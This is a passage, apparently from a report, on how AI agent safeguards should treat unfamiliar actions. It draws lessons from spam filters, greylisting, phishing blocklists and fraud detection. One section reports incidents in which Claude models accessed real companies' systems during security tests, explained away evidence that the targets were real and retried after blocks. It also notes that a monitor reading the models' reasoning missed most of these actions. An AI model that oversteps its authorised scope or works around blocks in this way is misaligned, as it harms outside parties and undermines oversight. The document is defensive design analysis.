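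The results are therefore more useful to a designer as a guide to when asking can work than as an algorithm to copy. They support asking about unfamiliar cases if the reviewer is reliable, the firm's rules are consistent and the safeguard can recognise what is unfamiliar. If any of these conditions is not met, asking fewer questions will probably increase risk.

### When there is nobody to ask

An agent that works at weekends may have no mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining is always safe and earns nothing, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Similar situations have similar results. At the start, the agent knows only that acting is worthwhile in one familiar situation.

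An agent that always acts on the first step can provably have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. Acting only some of the time, or waiting a fixed number of steps first, doesn't solve the problem. The agent has to take into account how unfamiliar each situation is. But caution also fails if every situation is far from the familiar one, because acting risks disaster, while abstaining gives up possible benefits and doesn't reveal whether acting would have been safe.

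The algorithm has the agent act by default in situations close to the familiar one, until evidence shows that a particular kind of case is harmful, and always abstain in situations further away. This is a sensible model for an unattended agent, but it assumes that the agent sees the results of its actions, which is reasonable for a failed payment but not for a hidden leak. An unattended agent should therefore hold unfamiliar disclosures until somebody returns, even if they are close to something it has done before.

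### Routing actions by reversibility and stakes

A designer can use more than one default. The cost comparison gives rough dividing lines for the office agent. If s is 2% and a prompt costs one dollar, allowing is cheaper than asking when L is below 50 dollars. Asking is cheaper than denying until m × L reaches about 440 dollars, where m is the share of sensitive cases that the reviewer wrongly approves. If the reviewer wrongly approves one in ten, L reaches that limit at 4,400 dollars. Above that, a person should do the job instead of the agent.

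The designer can also reduce L. If people report one harmful use in five, a limit of 10 dollars per use reduces the expected loss to 50 dollars, which is low enough for the agent to act without asking. Spending limits on new bank cards follow similar reasoning. A reliable way to undo the action also reduces L, if somebody notices the mistake in time.

Reversibility is a matter of degree, as *POLAR* (2026) points out in a survey of earlier research. Waghmare and Sufi distinguish five classes and suggest a policy for each:

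- If the action has no outside effect, the agent may act.
- If the agent can restore the earlier state, it may act and then notify the user.
- If a further action can put things right at a known, limited cost, the agent should ask or stay within an approved budget.
- If recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort, it should ask each time.
- If nobody can undo the action, the agent should never take it on its own authority. Any call that the software doesn't recognise also falls into this class.

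They set three conditions for true restoration. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. The personnel email fails the last condition as soon as the bookkeeper opens it. Deleting the email from the agent's memory wouldn't help. As *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes, software can always roll back the agent's own context, but it can undo only some of its effects on the world.

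An undo can succeed and still erase later work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that a colleague had since edited, they erased the colleague's work in all eight test cases. Merging the versions instead preserved that work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, the merge method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. An undo plan should therefore check for later changes before it restores anything.

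The five classes and the cost comparison together give a routing table for the office agent. In the table, "stakes" means the loss if recovery fails, and the dividing line assumes the reviewer who misses one sensitive case in ten.

| If the action turns out to be wrong | Stakes below about 4,400 dollars | Higher stakes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside the agent has changed | allow | allow, but check whatever the agent sends afterwards | opening the personnel folder |
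| The agent can restore the earlier state | save a copy, allow and notify | save a copy, allow a few items at a time and notify | renaming shared files |
| Somebody can put it right at a known cost | allow within a small budget | ask | ordering supplies that the shop will take back |
| Recovery needs outside help or unlimited effort | ask | deny | changing who can open a folder |
| Nobody can undo it, or the tool is unknown | ask | deny | emailing personnel files to an outsider |

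If nobody is available to answer, the agent should hold the action instead of asking. Some irreversible actions, such as confirming a meeting time with a new client, are too trivial to be worth a prompt. The safeguard can let them through if it has its own evidence that the content is harmless. Harms that can't sensibly be given a monetary value, such as the exposure of an employee's illness, belong in the higher-stakes column.

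The top row needs care because reading is often the first step of a leak. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that, once the agent has read something, treats any call that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have paused that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simple rule that requires confirmation before any change. The other 11 were covered only because the guard treats visiting a web page as a possible way for data to leave.

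Routing by reversibility did not reduce the number of prompts in that test. The guard would have produced 1,904 prompts in 1,209 harmless runs, and the simple rule 1,895. The reversibility classes are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft classifications with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were more severe. An owner should test the undo procedure for each important tool before relying on its label.

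### When the agent misjudges where it is

A routing table works only if somebody judges correctly what an action will affect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines online. The models' actions would have belonged in the top row of the table if the targets had been simulated, but the targets were real, so the actions belonged near the bottom.

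Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an earlier account of three of the incidents, described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed that the targets were part of the exercise. The September assessment was harsher. It found that the models were too ready to believe they were on a fake internet, although they had plenty of signs that it was real, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task.

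Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this. An internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real. That may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. Claude Mythos 5 kept finding reasons to believe it was in a simulation, and in reruns it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

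The conditions were unusual because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards of the released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Still, the incidents show a weakness in any design that relies on the agent to decide when to ask for help. The theorems about asking for help require the agent to recognise an unfamiliar situation, but these models explained away the unfamiliar evidence.

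A safeguard can make the same mistake if it relies on the agent's account. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. The safeguard should therefore identify the destination from evidence the agent did not write, such as a list of the firm's own test systems, and treat any system not on the list as real.

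The choice also has to allow for what the agent does after a refusal. Anthropic tested the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode on three of the incidents and concluded that it would have stopped the harm in two. In limited reruns, however, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action. After three refusals in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to approve the action, so the user learns that the agent is still trying.

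## How spam and phishing filters treat unknown senders

Email systems have chosen defaults for unfamiliar words, senders and links for more than twenty years. Spam filters have scored new words as neutral or slightly innocent, mail servers have delayed mail from new senders, and browsers have opened any link that wasn't on a list of known phishing sites. Each choice resembles a default that an agent could use in an unclassified context, and researchers and administrators have measured how well several of them work.

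### Scoring a word the filter has never seen

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a filter that learns from one person's mail. It counts how often each word occurs in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, then calculates the probability that a message containing the word is spam. When a new message arrives, the filter combines the fifteen word probabilities furthest from 0.5 and treats the message as spam if the result is above 0.9.

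Graham's filter gives a word with no history a spam probability of 0.4. He found this number by trial and error and justified it by noting that spam words "tend to be all too familiar." Because 0.4 is close to neutral, an unseen word is rarely among the fifteen used to score a message that also contains familiar words. But if all fifteen words are new, the formula gives 0.4^15 ÷ (0.4^15 + 0.6^15), or about a 0.2% chance that the message is spam, purely because the filter has no data on any of the words. A safeguard that combined the features of a tool call in this way would rate an unfamiliar tool, folder and recipient together as safer than any one of them alone.

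Graham originally gave unseen words a score of 0.2. Tim Peters, a developer of the Spambayes filter, found that raising the score to 0.5 cut the rate of missed spam by a third, according to an exchange that Robinson (2002) posted to the project's mailing list.

Words that have appeared only once or twice are a related problem. Graham's filter ignores them until they have occurred about five times. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, replaced this cutoff with a formula that moves gradually from the default score to the observed spam rate:

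f = (s × x + n × p) ÷ (s + n)

Here x is the score for a word with no history, n is the number of messages that contained the word, and p is the observed spam rate. The weight s determines how much evidence it takes to move the score away from x. The formula works as if the filter had already seen the word in s messages, a share x of which were spam. Robinson suggests starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5. An unseen word then scores 0.5. A word seen only in spam scores 0.75 after one message and 0.95 after ten.

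Robinson's version calculates the observed rate p by comparing the share of spam that contains the word with the share of legitimate mail that does, instead of using raw counts. Peters expected people to keep training the filter on spam but stop adding legitimate mail, which would make raw counts increasingly misleading. An agent's safeguard is likely to have the opposite imbalance, because complaints about overblocking arrive faster than reports of leaks. Comparing shares would correct for that, except where a whole type of leak goes unreported.

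For the office agent, x could be 2%, the illustrative share of new contexts that are sensitive. With s = 1, a single confirmed harmful use raises the estimate to 51%. Five confirmed harmless uses lower it to 0.33%, just under the 0.4% at which allowing becomes better than denying. With s = 10, getting below 0.4% would take more than 40 harmless uses. The designer's choice of s therefore determines how many harmless uses a new context needs before the safeguard allows it.

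Only uses that somebody has checked should count as harmless. If people report one harmful use in five, a sensitive context has a 33% chance of producing no reports in its first five uses. The formula also gives only an average estimate, and a more cautious safeguard could use a bound that allows for how little data there is.

Spambayes marks messages with an overall score near 0.5 as uncertain so that the user can take a closer look, which is a mild form of ask-first. Robinson's overall score can be near 0.5 because there is little evidence or because there is strong evidence on both sides, as when someone forwards a spam message to a friend to discuss it. An agent's safeguard should distinguish these cases, because a lack of evidence means a person needs to judge a new context, while conflicting evidence may mean that two stored lessons contradict each other and need correcting.

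More precise features make a filter more accurate but leave it with fewer examples of each. Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* describes a later version of his filter that treats "free" in a subject line as a different word from "free" in the body of a message. It gives "free" a spam probability of 98% in the subject line and 65% in the body, whereas the original filter gave both 76%. But each form of the word appears less often, so more of the forms the filter encounters are new. A safeguard that distinguishes salary files sent to the bookkeeper from salary files sent to anyone else has the same problem. It could fall back on evidence about salary files in general, as long as it gives that evidence little weight.

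### Waiting for enough examples

A filter can also wait to use what it has learned until it has received enough mail. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, combines a learned word filter with a large set of fixed rules. By default, the learned part has no effect until it has processed 200 spam messages and 200 legitimate ones, according to SpamAssassin's help page *Bayes doesn't seem to be working for me!* The developers chose this number because many installations run unattended, and experiments showed that lower thresholds needed more supervision. As few as ten of each can work if someone corrects the early mistakes.

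Meanwhile, SpamAssassin's fixed rules work from the first message. Each rule adds or subtracts points, and by default SpamAssassin marks a message as spam when its total reaches five. According to the manual, a rule can have different scores depending on whether the learned filter is on. This is useful for agents too, because a base safeguard that works well alongside a learned one may be too lenient on its own. Its designer should tune and test it separately for the period before the learned safeguard takes effect.

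The number 200 is harder to apply to the office agent, which enters about 1.2 new sensitive contexts a week. If each produces one report before the safeguard learns to block it, collecting 200 reports would take more than three years. Collecting ten would take about two months, but only with the kind of supervision SpamAssassin's developers were trying to avoid.

Requiring a minimum number of training messages for the whole filter solves only the initial cold start. Once SpamAssassin has the 400 messages it requires, the learned filter can affect the score of any message, including one unlike anything in its training data. An agent's safeguard therefore also needs to check how much experience it has with the particular context.

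### Making new senders wait

Greylisting is a way for a mail server to test an unknown sender without reading the message. Kucherawy and Crocker (2012), in *Email Greylisting*, an internet standards document, recommend a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. A computer connects to the mail server and gives the sender's and recipient's addresses.
2. The server looks up the computer's network address together with those two email addresses. If the combination is new, the server records the time and replies with a temporary error, which means "try again later".
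3. An ordinary mail server keeps the message and tries again. Much of the software that sends spam simply moves on to the next victim.
4. If the sender tries again between one minute and 24 hours later, the server accepts the message. A retry after that counts as a new first attempt.
5. From then on, the server accepts mail from that network address without delay. It deletes the record if the address sends nothing for a while, by default at least a week.

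Greylisting, which temporarily rejects mail from unknown senders, should in theory work because spammers don't retry or because the delay gives blocklists time to identify them. Levine, an author and consultant who ran a greylisting server, tested both theories around 2011 using a week of logs covering 10,616 network addresses. About 36% never retried and another 31% retried only within the first minute, so greylisting stopped about two thirds of them. Only 5.3% were on a blocklist when they came back, and Levine thought even that figure overstated the benefit of waiting. The few senders added to blocklists later mostly appeared there hours or days afterwards. A reader pointed out that the logs did not show how long senders waited before retrying, so a longer delay might have done better.

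Spammers could defeat greylisting by retrying, and some did. In *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*, Pagani, De Astis and colleagues ran malware from four families that had sent about 70% of the world's spam in 2014. Greylisting stopped three of them completely. The fourth, Kelihos, waited at least 300 seconds before retrying, the default delay in popular greylisting software, and it still got through when the researchers increased the delay to six hours. Greylisting was more than ten years old by then, yet most of the spam software had not adapted.

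Greylisting can also delay or block legitimate mail. At a university department with a five-minute delay, only half of the greylisted messages that got through arrived within ten minutes, and some took more than 50. Pagani and colleagues could not tell how many of these were legitimate, so they also sent mail from ten popular webmail services to a server with a six-hour delay. Two services stopped retrying before the six hours were over, one after about half an hour. Five used several network addresses for the same message, which can make a retry look like it came from a new sender.

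Greylisting delays infrequent senders the most. Kucherawy and Crocker point out that these senders' records may expire between messages, so the server treats them as unknown nearly every time. A company that changes its network addresses also becomes unknown again. Most mail comes from a fairly stable set of senders, so after a training period the delays affect only a small share of it. An agent's safeguard would likewise burden rare contexts the most.

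Passing the test can also earn a sender too much trust. After one successful retry, the server accepts all later mail from the same network address, whatever it contains. Several senders can share an address, so a spammer may get through because another sender passed the test. An agent's safeguard can make similar mistakes when it learns overly broad lessons.

For agents, a delay helps only if something during it separates good actions from bad ones. Retrying does not, because an agent will usually retry a harmful action as readily as a harmless one. That leaves new evidence, which may not arrive in time, judging by Levine's logs. The earlier estimate of 1,530 dollars a week for a one-hour delay was based on somebody catching half of the sensitive cases. If somebody catches only one in twenty, the cost rises to 2,880 dollars, slightly less than the 3,000 dollars for allowing everything. An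 owner who wants to use delays should therefore decide who will review the held actions, and when.

The owner can also test a delay before enforcing it. Kucherawy and Crocker describe administrators who log what greylisting would have done to each message, then compare the log with the messages that turned out to be spam. With the same kind of log for an agent, the owner could see which actions the safeguard would have held and whether an hour's delay would have made any difference.

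### How long phishing blocklists take

Graham predicted that good word filters would leave spammers with little more than a bland sentence and a link. Filtering would then depend on the link. Phishing emails often use a link to send people to a fake website that asks for their password or bank details. Browsers check links against blocklists of known phishing sites and warn the user if one matches. A site that isn't on the list opens normally unless some other check catches it, so a blocklist on its own is a default-allow system.

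The first people to visit a phishing site get little protection from blocklists. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (2009) tested eight browser toolbars on 191 phishing sites that were less than half an hour old. Most of the toolbars' blocklists caught under 20% of the sites at first. After 12 hours, the blocklists included 47% to 83% of the sites, but much of the damage was probably done by then, because 63% of the campaigns lasted less than two hours.

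*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured visits to phishing pages. Many of these pages load logos or other files from the real company's website, which leaves a trace in that company's logs. Working with a large financial services company, the researchers recorded 4.8 million visits by potential victims over a year. The average attack lasted 21 hours from first visit to last. Security organisations detected it about nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings peaked seven hours after that. About 62% of the visits came before detection. At least 7.4% of visitors went on to suffer fraud.

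The largest tenth of the attacks accounted for 89% of the visitors, and some attacks stayed online for as long as nine months. An owner who measured only the typical delay would therefore miss most of the damage.

More recent measurements also show long delays. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim et al., 2025) tracked 286,237 phishing links for five months, checking every 30 minutes whether each site was still online. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist built into Chrome, Firefox and Safari, listed 18.4% of the links, taking 4.5 days on average. Half of the sites went offline within five and a half hours, and 84% of all the sites went offline before Safe Browsing detected them. The sites it listed tended to stay online longer.

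The two studies measured blocklist speed from different starting points, so their figures do not show that blocklists have become slower since 2020. Lee and colleagues measured from when a site appeared in a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, whereas Oest and colleagues measured from the first visit. The earlier study also covered only attacks on one company. The 2025 figures are not based on visitor counts, so the share of people who arrived before a warning could be higher or lower than 62%.

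Some of the delay occurs because blocklists share information poorly. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared several blocklists and found that one typically listed a phishing domain about two months after the Anti-Phishing Working Group had. Reporting missed sites improves detection, but it protects only people who visit after the report. When the *PhishLang* (2024) project found sites that the major lists had missed, it reported them and tracked detection for up to a week. Safe Browsing's detection of one evasive type rose from 35% to 73%, and Microsoft SmartScreen's detection of another rose from 18% to 86%.

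Protecting the first visitor to a phishing site requires a check that does not depend on having seen the site before. In the 2009 test, two toolbars that combined blocklists with checks for suspicious features caught significantly more new phishing sites than those that used blocklists alone. None of the toolbars wrongly flagged any of 15,345 legitimate links. This supports giving an agent both a memory of past mistakes and a base safeguard that examines the action itself.

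A system can also generalize from each report. *PhishLumos* (2025) starts from a single phishing link and writes rules that match other sites in the same campaign. The rules found 77,391 links that were missing from the researchers' original data. Of these, 80.5% were later flagged by at least one of 90 security engines, and the status of the rest is unclear. The rules matched none of a set of top-ranking websites, but that is an easy test because false alarms are more likely to hit small, obscure sites. The office agent's safeguard also risks false alarms when it turns one leak into a rule about all personnel records.

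### Where agents differ from email

Spam filters favour letting mail through because losing a legitimate email is worse than receiving spam. Graham considered it about ten times as bad. At that ratio, blocking is the better choice only when the probability of spam is above 10/11, or 91%, which is very close to the 0.9 threshold in Graham's filter. In the office example, a miss is 250 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 0.4%. A designer who copied a spam filter's settings would also copy its bias towards letting things through, including the mildly innocent score it gives anything new.

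Graham decided against filtering strangers more strictly, because an old friend might write from a new address. The office agent might likewise find a new address for the bookkeeper. Holding the salary figures until somebody has phoned to check takes a few minutes, but sending them to an impostor could do lasting harm. The agent's safeguard should therefore be stricter when the recipient's identity is uncertain, although the same uncertainty made Graham more lenient.

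Email users can also recover easily from false alarms by checking the spam folder. The SpamAssassin manual advises against automatically deleting messages that score above the usual five points, and suggests a threshold of 15 or more for anyone who still wants to do so. A safeguard can similarly put blocked actions in a queue, where the user can release them. This reduces the harm from wrongly blocking an action but not from wrongly allowing one, since neither a folder nor a queue can recover a leaked file.

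People may not check the queue carefully, either. Graham warned that as filters improve, users pay less attention to the spam folder and are more likely to overlook a legitimate message in it. In the office agent's queue, the risk would be overlooking a harmful context among harmless ones. About 59 of the 60 new contexts in a typical week are harmless, so a person will almost always be right to release one, and may well release the harmful one too.

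Spam filters also get more feedback than an agent's safeguards do. Anyone who opens a spam message can recognise it and report it with a click, so one user may give a filter thousands of labelled examples. Phishing is closer to the agent's situation, because the victim often does not realise that anything is wrong.

One report to a phishing blocklist can protect millions of people, because the same site threatens all of them. Shared blocklists can also protect an agent from some dangers, such as a web address that an attacker uses against many firms. A firm's private rules about who may see a sick note won't be on a shared list, so the safeguard has to learn them locally or get them from the owner. A web address that is missing from the blocklist may be too new for anyone to have reported, so the safeguard should treat it as unknown.

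## How fraud detection treats new customers and cards

Payment companies also have to decide how to treat customers they don't know. If a company approves a stolen card, somebody loses the value of the goods, but if it refuses an honest customer, the shop loses a sale and perhaps all of that customer's later business. Payment systems therefore use tools that fall between approving and refusing outright, including risk scores, data from other merchants and limits that rise with good conduct.

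### Scoring a card with no history

A new card still has features in common with cards already in the system. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's talk about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, gives examples such as whether the buyer's internet address matches the country that issued the card and whether the address belongs to a known anonymising service. Stripe's model combines thousands of these features to predict whether the cardholder will later dispute the payment as fraud, so its score for a new card reflects what happened to similar payments.

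General features can reveal a new type of attack. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes criminals who linked stolen credit cards to fake accounts, topped up the accounts and cashed out through dishonest merchants. The platform already had a general signal for devices that disguise their identity, and although it wasn't designed to detect card fraud, the number of users it flagged closely followed the attack. An agent's safeguard could likewise treat a web address registered that morning as suspicious before learning anything about a particular kind of leak.

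The company that processes a shop's payments has often seen a card that is new to the shop. Stripe, which handled $1.9 trillion of payments in 2025, puts the chance that it has seen a card before at 92%. Even a network that large has no history for about one charge in twelve. When the network does have a card's history, the person using the card may still be a thief who stole it recently.

### Limits that rise with good conduct

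A bank can start a newcomer with low transaction limits. Since July 2026, Nigerian banks have had to limit transactions during the first 24 hours after a customer activates a mobile banking app. Each bank chooses its own limit, but the Central Bank of Nigeria (2026) sets a maximum of 20,000 naira. SCP's *Device Binding and Transaction Caps* (2026) attributes the rules to losses from account takeovers and SIM-swap fraud, in which a criminal gains control of the victim's phone number.

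The Nigerian limit also applies to established customers who activate the app on a new phone, since a customer's good record does not show who is holding the phone. An agent's safeguard should reset its limits in the same way, so the office agent's 25,000 earlier calls should not allow it to send a large first payment to an unknown supplier.

Some countries use waiting periods. A rule in Singapore imposes at least 12 hours of restrictions after high-risk actions such as adding a new payee, according to the Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026). The Singapore bank DBS advises customers to add recipients at least a day before they need to pay them, in its help page *Cooling Period for selected digibank transactions*. Malta's central bank allows banks to delay a remotely requested limit increase by up to six hours, but only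 if they identify a risk of fraud, according to BusinessNow's *central bank sets new anti fraud expectations for instant payments*.

The Reserve Bank of India proposes a one-hour delay on transfers of 10,000 rupees or more, during which the payer could cancel. Transfers above that amount make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost. How much of that money the delay would save depends on whether victims realise their mistake within the hour.

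In many cases, people may not notice fraud in time to stop it. WTOP's *Thailand requires banks to cap most online transfers at $1,500 daily* (2025) reports that scammers needed an average of three minutes to move half of the stolen funds. Unlike a delay, which only gives somebody time to notice the fraud, a cap limits the loss even if nobody does.

Patient criminals can get around limits that rise with good conduct. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) describes "account warming", in which a fraudster builds a routine-looking history before misusing an account. If the office agent's payment limit for a new supplier starts at 100 dollars and doubles after each checked invoice, it reaches 6,400 dollars by the seventh invoice. A criminal could send six genuine small invoices and then a large fake one. The owner should therefore require a separate check on large payments, however good the supplier's record.

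### What it costs to refuse honest customers

Few published sources compare how often new and established customers are declined. Forter's undated page *Are new shoppers falling out of your funnel forever?* reports that new shoppers are five to seven times as likely to be declined. It also states that 40% of people declined on a first visit will not try that merchant's site again. Forter sells fraud prevention, so it has an interest in making other companies' tools look bad. The ratio also does not show how many declines were mistakes, since new customers may commit more fraud.

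The best recent figures on mistaken refusals combine new and existing customers. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) surveyed 1,278 merchant professionals in late 2025. About 65% estimated that they mistakenly refuse between 2% and 10% of orders, mostly towards the lower end. The average reported fraud rate was 3.5% of orders, so mistaken refusals may be about as common as fraud. But merchants can only estimate how many refused orders were legitimate, because they never see how those orders would have turned out.

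According to Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024), cardholders are 2.5 times less likely to use a card again once it has failed more than three times. An older American Banker article, *Consumers have little patience for false card declines*, cites an estimate that card issuers wrongly declined $118 billion of transactions a year, compared with about $9 billion of fraud losses in retail. These amounts are not directly comparable, because a declined sale costs the shop only its profit on that sale, and the customer may pay in another way.

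A shop that considers only the current order can badly underestimate the cost of a false alarm. Suppose an honest order earns 5 dollars, a fraudulent one costs 100, and a new customer who stays is worth another 100 dollars over time. Under the earlier break-even formula, v/(v + L), the shop should refuse any order with more than about a 5% chance of fraud. If 40% of wrongly refused customers never return, refusing an honest order costs up to 45 dollars, and the threshold rises to 31%. For an agent, the equivalent loss occurs when an owner tires of wrong blocks and turns the safeguard off.

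### Labels that arrive late

A fraud model learns from labels that record whether each payment was fraudulent, and these labels often take days or weeks to arrive. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured this delay in a real system. Only 1% of defrauded cards had been blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Treating every card not blocked after one day as honest would have mislabelled 70% of the defrauded cards.

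Formal disputes can take even longer. Manapat describes training a model at the end of December on payments from January to September and testing it on payments from October. The 60-day gap gave cardholders time to notice and dispute fraud, but it also kept the model from learning about the latest attacks. Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, puts the usual wait for card payments at about 90 to 120 days.

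Waiting longer makes the labels more complete but the model more out of date. In one of Dhama's hypothetical examples, victims of fraud in real-time payments report only 20% of cases, and the median report arrives after 139 days. Anyone training a model on these reports would have to wait almost a year for its bias to become tolerable. Criminals can make this worse by targeting the types of payment where reports arrive most slowly.

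*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that delayed labels make a model's estimates lag but don't bias them if the delay is unrelated to the model's decisions and to whether the payment was fraudulent. For an agent, harmful actions are likely to have longer delays, since leaks take longer to surface than failed payments.

While they wait, companies can use faster evidence such as manual reviews, which usually take minutes to hours according to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018). *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda from the travel company Booking.com, describes investigators who write a temporary rule when they discover a new attack. The rule blocks similar payments until the model learns to recognise them. An agent's owner could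 do the same after a leak, then replace the rule with a more precise one once there are more examples.

### Why blocked payments teach so little

Fraud detection has a selective labels problem, because a system gets outcome data only for payments it approves. A customer may dispute an approved payment, but when a payment is blocked, the system never learns whether it was fraudulent. Blocking more payments therefore leaves it with less information about whether its blocks were correct.

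Dhama illustrates how much evidence can disappear, using a hypothetical network with 10,000 fraudulent payments a month:

- The network declines 4,000 of them, so their outcomes remain unknown.
- Of the 6,000 it approves, nobody reports 2,000.
- Another 1,500 reports arrive too late for training.
- About 200 of the remaining 2,500 have the wrong label.

The model can learn from only about 2,300 correctly labelled frauds, and these come disproportionately from banks that report fraud quickly and reliably.

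Blocking payments can make a fraud model worse when a company retrains it. Manapat describes a second model that performed much worse than the first, although it was trained with the same method on the same amount of data from a year later. The main reason was that the first model had been blocking payments, so the new data no longer showed what would happen without it. This mattered more than any change in criminals' tactics.

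A strict default for newcomers has the same effect. Dhama points out that if a bank refuses every payment from a certain kind of merchant, no method can recover the fraud rate for those payments from the bank's own data. The bank can only extrapolate from other payments it has approved. A mistaken belief that the whole group is dangerous could therefore last indefinitely.

In payments, missed fraud is often discovered eventually, while wrong blocks tend to stay hidden. *SR-Fraud* (2026) identifies this imbalance as an obstacle to correcting a system that blocks too much. The office agent has the opposite imbalance, because its leaks are harder to notice than its blocks. The office manager can also usually say whether a blocked email was acceptable. A payment company can't rely on a customer's complaint in the same way, because a thief could complain too. But an agent's wrong blocks can also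 stay hidden if it works unattended and gives up on a task without reporting it.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer that always checks the claims it considers most likely to be fraudulent may never learn the true pattern of fraud, however many it checks. The paper proposes selecting claims at random, with more suspicious claims more likely to be chosen. The insurer still finds a good deal of fraud but also learns about claims it would otherwise not have checked.

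### Releasing a random sample

A payment company can measure its mistakes by approving a small random share of the payments it would normally block. Manapat gives an example with invented numbers, in which a model assigns a risk score to each of a million payments. The company would normally block the 100,000 payments that score above 50, but it releases 5% of them at random. Each released payment represents 20 similar ones, so its outcome has a weight of 20.

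| Risk score | Payments | Outcomes observed | Frauds observed | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

Blocking every payment above 50 would catch 80,000 of the estimated 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Of the 5,000 payments released as a sample, 1,000 were legitimate, which implies that the rule would also refuse about 20,000 legitimate payments. Without the sample, the company would have seen only the 10,000 frauds below 50 and might have concluded that about 1.1% of payments were fraudulent, instead of 9%.

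The 95% margin of error on the estimate of 80,000 is about 1,100 with 5,000 releases, but would be about 11,000 with 50. The company can apply the same weights to the released payments when it trains its next model, so that they also represent the payments it continued to block.

Releasing 5% of payments at every score is wasteful, because the company learns little from approving a payment that is almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the threshold and very few with the highest scores. Each released payment is then weighted by one divided by its probability of release, so a payment with a 20% chance counts as five and a payment with a one in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000. A single surprising outcome among the rarely released payments can therefore greatly change the estimate. Manapat suggests treating the deliberate losses as a budget, such as $10,000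 a month.

Companies can also try to learn from blocked payments without releasing any. *Virtual Control Group* (2022) estimates the outcomes of blocked payments from those of approved payments with similar scores. This should work best near the blocking threshold, where approved and blocked payments are most alike.

eBay has tried a more elaborate approach. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fraud model on 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked ones without. For the blocked payments, training relied mainly on a newer model's risk score and the type of buyer. At a setting that caught 80% of fraud by value, the share of blocked money that was fraudulent rose from about 50% to 55%, compared with training on approved payments alone. The advantage was less consistent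 at a setting that caught 90%, where the older approach did better in three of the four test months. The researchers could calculate these results only from payments with known outcomes, so the test does not directly show whether the model judged the blocked ones correctly.

### When one release could do too much harm

Random release makes sense when losses are small enough to average out. A payment company can refund a victim and budget for the cost, but the office firm can't make an employee's illness private again. The earlier results on irreversible harm apply here, because better decisions later do not undo a catastrophe. The employee also never agreed to take part in an experiment that mainly benefits the firm.

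Small organisations would learn very little in return. Suppose the office agent's safeguard would block all 60 new contexts each week, but 5% are released at random. That releases three a week, and if 2% of new contexts are sensitive, a harmful action would get through about once every 17 weeks. Collecting ten harmful examples would take more than three years. Stripe's method depends on a volume of payments that few agent owners can match.

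An owner usually has a safer option, which is to review a random sample of blocked actions without carrying them out, so that nobody's data is exposed. A person who knows the firm can often tell from an email and its attachment whether sending it would have been acceptable. The results are then weighted in the same way. If the safeguard blocks 200 actions and a reviewer finds that eight of ten chosen at random were harmless, the best estimate is 160 wrong blocks, although with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from about 90 to 195.

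Random release can still be useful for actions that are easy to reverse, such as ordering supplies that the shop will take back. The owner should decide in advance which actions qualify and exclude everything else, including actions whose consequences are unknown.

### Adapting these methods to agents

An agent's limits need to match the kind of harm. A dollar cap works for payments, but a cap on the number of emails would not have protected the personnel folder, because one email was enough to expose it. A better starting limit would let the agent send a single requested file but never a whole folder. That limit should rise only after somebody has checked the results. Some kinds of data should always have a limit of zero, because sharing even one sick note may do too much harm.

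Under a proposal from the Reserve Bank of India, if an account received more than its annual limit, the bank would record the excess as "shadow credit", which the customer could not spend until the bank was satisfied that the payment was genuine. After 30 days without a satisfactory explanation, the money would go back to the sender. An office agent could similarly share a locked file that the bookkeeper can't open until the office manager approves it. Work could continue up to the approval step, and if the transfer were cancelled before then, there would be nothing to recover because the bookkeeper would not have opened the file.

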